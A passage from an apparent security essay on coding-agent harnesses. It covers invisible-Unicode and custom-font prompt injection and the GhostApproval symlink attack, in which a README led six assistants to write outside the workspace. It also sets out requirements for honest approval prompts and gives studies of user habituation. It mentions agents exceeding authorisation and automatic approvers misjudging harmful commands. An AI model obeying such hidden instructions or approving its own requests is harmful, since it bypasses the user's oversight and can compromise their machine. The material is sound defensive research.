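Tag characters are the easiest to handle, because a harness can remove them everywhere except in the flag emoji that use them. Joiners need more care. Graves recommends filtering for the patterns that hidden messages produce. In his test, a 12-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters in a row, a run that no language needs. An attacker could spread them out, so the filter should also check whether each joiner stands between characters that can use it.

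Cleaning text can also damage files that an agent edits. If the model reads a cleaned copy of a Persian translation file and then rewrites the whole file, the non-joiners disappear from the project. The harness should keep the original and apply only the model's changes to it.

Character filters don't help when formatting makes the displayed text differ from the source. The security company LayerX made a web page whose HTML read like video game fan fiction. A custom font displayed that text as different words, which urged the user to run harmful commands. An assistant that reads only the HTML can't see those words, so it may wrongly tell the user that the page is safe. Comparing the HTML with a screenshot could reveal the difference, as it could with an accessibility tree.

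### Who treats these as vulnerabilities?

Vendors mostly agree about remote images and disagree about invisible text.

| Vendor or project | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | EchoLeak | Rated it critical and fixed it |
| Cursor | Images in diagrams | Fixed it in two stages |
| Google | Tag characters in Gemini | Declined to act |
| GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket | Direction marks in code | Made them visible |
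| Rust | Direction marks in code | Compiler reports an error |
| GCC, a C and C++ compiler | Direction marks in code | Compiler gives a warning |
| LLVM, another compiler project | Direction marks in code | Added a check to a separate tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | Direction marks in code | Left the problem to code editors |

Microsoft still issues CVE numbers for leaks of this general kind even when customers don't have to do anything, as with *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Other vendors respond more slowly. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that Grok was still leaking users' chats, although xAI had known since June.

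*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by a researcher called vict0ni, demonstrates the attack that Google refused to fix. The title of a calendar invitation looks like "Meeting" to the user but contains more text for Gemini, which reads the event aloud differently. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that the attacker still has to deceive a person.

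Google is right that a stranger could also put a false statement in the visible part of an invitation, but users can spot a suspicious title only if they can see it. Google's argument is even weaker for an agent with tools, because hidden text may lead to an action without deceiving anyone. Removing tag characters has almost no downside, and three of the six assistants that FireTail tested already appeared to do it.

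The Java team has a better case, because a compiler's job is to translate code and the deception happens in the program that displays it. Boucher and Anderson reply that compilers already warn about other well-known dangers, and that a check in the compiler protects people whatever editor they use. Of the 19 suppliers they first contacted, nine committed to a fix. Agents are another reason to check in both compilers and editors, because a developer may approve a script in an editor and an agent may then run it without any compiler having examined it.

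## Does an approval prompt show what will really happen?

A developer who approves an agent's command relies on a program to display the command faithfully and on the harness to carry out the action the prompt describes. Several popular coding agents have described one action and carried out another. The developer also needs to be able to tell that the prompt is genuine, but prompts in a terminal give no proof of this.

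### The trusted path

In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of computer systems. The higher grades required a trusted path, a channel between the user and the trusted computing base that other software cannot imitate or alter. One threat it addressed was a program that shows a fake login screen and records the password.

The usual way to open a trusted path is a secure attention key, a key combination that the operating system handles itself and never passes to ordinary programs. On Windows, it is Ctrl+Alt+Delete. A fake login screen therefore can't respond to it, and Windows shows its own screen instead. Windows can also display requests for administrator rights on a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can't draw or click.

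An approval prompt in a terminal has no such protection. The harness prints it in the same window as test output and README text, and the window doesn't show which program wrote each character. Text from an untrusted source can therefore imitate a prompt or change a real one, as control codes in OpenClaw's tool titles could. The terminal emulator also doesn't reserve a key that always opens the harness and never another program.

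A computer-use agent could also click "Allow" on its own request if the prompt appears on the desktop it controls. A safer harness shows the prompt where the agent can neither draw nor click, such as in a window outside the virtual machine or on the user's phone. Switching to that window or device briefly interrupts the user's work, so this approach suits rare, serious requests best.

Even a perfect trusted path proves only which program drew the prompt. A genuine prompt can still leave out the one fact that matters.

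### Five requirements for a prompt

A user's "yes" is useful only if it refers to the action that follows. Jiang and colleagues' condition for clicks applies here as well: the action has to mean the same thing when it runs as it did when the user checked it. Five requirements follow from this:

1. **The harness describes the action, not the model.** The model may have read a hostile README, and its summary could repeat the stranger's false explanation.
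2. **The prompt shows the canonical path and the full command.** A link can have a harmless name, and the dangerous part of a long command may come after the point where the display cuts it off.
3. **The harness runs exactly what it showed.** Otherwise another process could change the file or the command while the user is reading.
4. **Nothing takes effect before the user agrees.** An "Undo" button can restore a file, but it can't take back a password that has already left the computer.
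5. **One approval covers one action.** The user has judged only the action on the screen, and a later one that looks similar may do something else.

Anthropic applies the reasoning behind the first requirement to its automatic check on Claude Code's actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness removes the agent's messages and its descriptions of tool calls before the check, so the agent can't argue for a bad decision. When Anthropic left in those messages and the tools' output, the check did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic tested a model, but a reassuring explanation could presumably mislead a person too. If the harness shows the model's explanation, it should label it as the model's and put it below the facts.

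The second requirement is enough for a file edit, where the prompt can show every changed line, but not for a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. In some workspaces, the same command can delete the source code and the project's history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of 290 problem reports, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files.

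Nobody can reliably predict what a stranger's test suite will do from the command that runs it. But the harness can show what the sandbox prevents, for example that the command can write only in the workspace and has no network access. The developer then approves limits that the kernel enforces, which are easier to judge than the program's likely behaviour.

### The requirements applied to one edit

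Suppose the agent decides that the failing test needs a new value in `test-config.json`, a file in the stranger's repository. The file is really a symbolic link to the developer's shell profile. A weak harness asks "Edit test-config.json?" and then follows the link. A harness that meets the five requirements works differently:

1. It resolves the link and opens the real file without changing it.
2. It compares the file's contents with the proposed contents.
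3. It shows the real location and each changed line, with control characters and invisible characters in visible notation.
4. It waits for the answer and leaves the file alone in the meantime.
5. After a "yes", it checks that the contents are still the same, then writes exactly the change it showed to the file it opened in step 1.
6. It discards the approval, so the next edit needs a new one.

The top of the prompt might look like this:

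```
Edit a file OUTSIDE the workspace?
Requested name:  test-config.json
Real location:   /Users/dev/.zshrc
Change:          1 line added (shown below)
```

Opening the file only once keeps anyone from redirecting the write, as with an approved folder. If the contents have changed by step 5, the harness should show a new prompt. A stricter harness would refuse edits to a shell profile instead of prompting for approval, since an agent rarely has a good reason to change that file while fixing a test.

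### GhostApproval

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a test of six coding assistants. The test used a repository in which a file with an ordinary name is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, along with a README containing an instruction to change it. All six assistants could be made to write to the sensitive file outside the workspace, which could give an attacker lasting access to the developer's machine.

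| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report; later versions resolve links |
| Cursor | A list of changes under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
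| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | No prompt at all | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity broke the second requirement because they asked about one file and wrote to another. Amazon Q and Windsurf broke the fourth requirement. A developer who clicked "Reject" in Windsurf would have believed nothing had happened, although the change was already on the disk. Augment gave the user nothing to approve and also read files through links without asking.

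In Claude Code, Amazon Q and Augment, the model detected that the file was not what its name suggested. This appeared in the reasoning of Claude Code's model, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. A warning from the model could help as an extra, but the harness can't depend on it, because another model might miss the link or be misled by an excuse for it in the README. The harness can resolve the link with ordinary code, which requires no judgement.

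Wiz recommends resolving links before showing the prompt, warning clearly about any file outside the workspace, and never writing before the user agrees. A kernel rule that blocks writes outside the workspace would also have stopped the edits, whatever the prompt showed.

#### Whose responsibility is a misleading folder?

Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and released fixes in May and June 2026. Anthropic closed the report a day after receiving it. It replied that the attack was outside its threat model because the user has to confirm trust in a folder before a session starts and had also approved the edit. Wiz objects that approval means little when the prompt names the wrong file, but leaves open whether the tool or the user should recognise a hostile workspace.

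Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a developer trusts a hostile repository and lets an agent run its tests without a sandbox, the repository's code already runs with all the developer's permissions. An accurate edit prompt would block one route of attack but would not prevent this.

But the argument doesn't explain why Claude Code still asks the user to approve edits after they have trusted the folder. Asking makes sense only if trusting the folder doesn't already approve every edit. The agent also changed a file outside the folder, which that trust doesn't cover. On this point, the three companies that fixed the flaw have the better case.

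Anthropic has since made a similar change to Claude Code. Wiz reports that versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz it had added a link warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before the report, as a result of its own review. Wiz lists a newer version, 2.1.42, in its summary of the findings. The first warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company explains the difference. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says there is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

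### How carefully do people read prompts?

An accurate prompt protects only users who read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Neither rate proves that users approve prompts carelessly.

In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

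This decline is consistent with habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps repeating. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so developers might take more care with their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to let a model approve actions by default, which gave it a reason to make human review look bad. Models that approve actions automatically have also misjudged harmful commands.

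Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower. About 32% said they check which file a request names, a sensible habit that would not have protected them from GhostApproval.

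Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to check approval prompts more carefully than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

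In the survey, developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The cause is unclear from the survey, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people read prompts.

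Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without careful checking. This may be because cautious people both inspect diffs and check sensitive actions, or because a diff gives the reader something definite to check. The second explanation, if right, would be an argument for showing the exact change in every edit prompt.

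### Asking less often, within firmer limits

The fifth requirement makes habituation worse. If every action needs its own approval, a long task can produce hundreds of prompts, and users look for a way to stop them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Many users have also written standing rules that allow any Python command, which in effect allows everything. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

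A harness might instead learn from past answers and stop asking about actions that the user always approves. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired of being asked.

A better solution is to reduce the number of actions that need approval. NVIDIA would keep its list of files that no approval can unlock, but otherwise let the agent freely read and write files in the workspace, except for configuration files. It could also allow specific exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one particular key. Everything else would be blocked unless the user approved it case by case.

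Prompts then become a rare fallback for situations nobody foresaw. Sandboxing has considerably reduced the number of prompts in practice, according to its developers' own figures. In the README example, the agent could edit the source code and run the tests without interrupting the developer, and a request to contact an unknown server would stand out.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help run scientific computations, makes a similar distinction. The agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. Writing anywhere else in the home folder always needs approval, because it could change a shell profile or the agent's own settings. The developers adopted this rule after trying out the deployed system.

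Fewer prompts do not help if an inattentive user still makes the remaining decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

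The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, and nobody had real money or messages at stake.

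These results are compatible with NVIDIA's proposal, because an "ask" rule sets no limit. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. The study suggests that people are reluctant to commit in advance, so a harness should come with firm limits already in place rather than rely on users to write them.

People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the model presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since many developers probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. It is reasonable to ask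 developers to judge whether a plan fits the task, but the harness still has to enforce the limits on each command.
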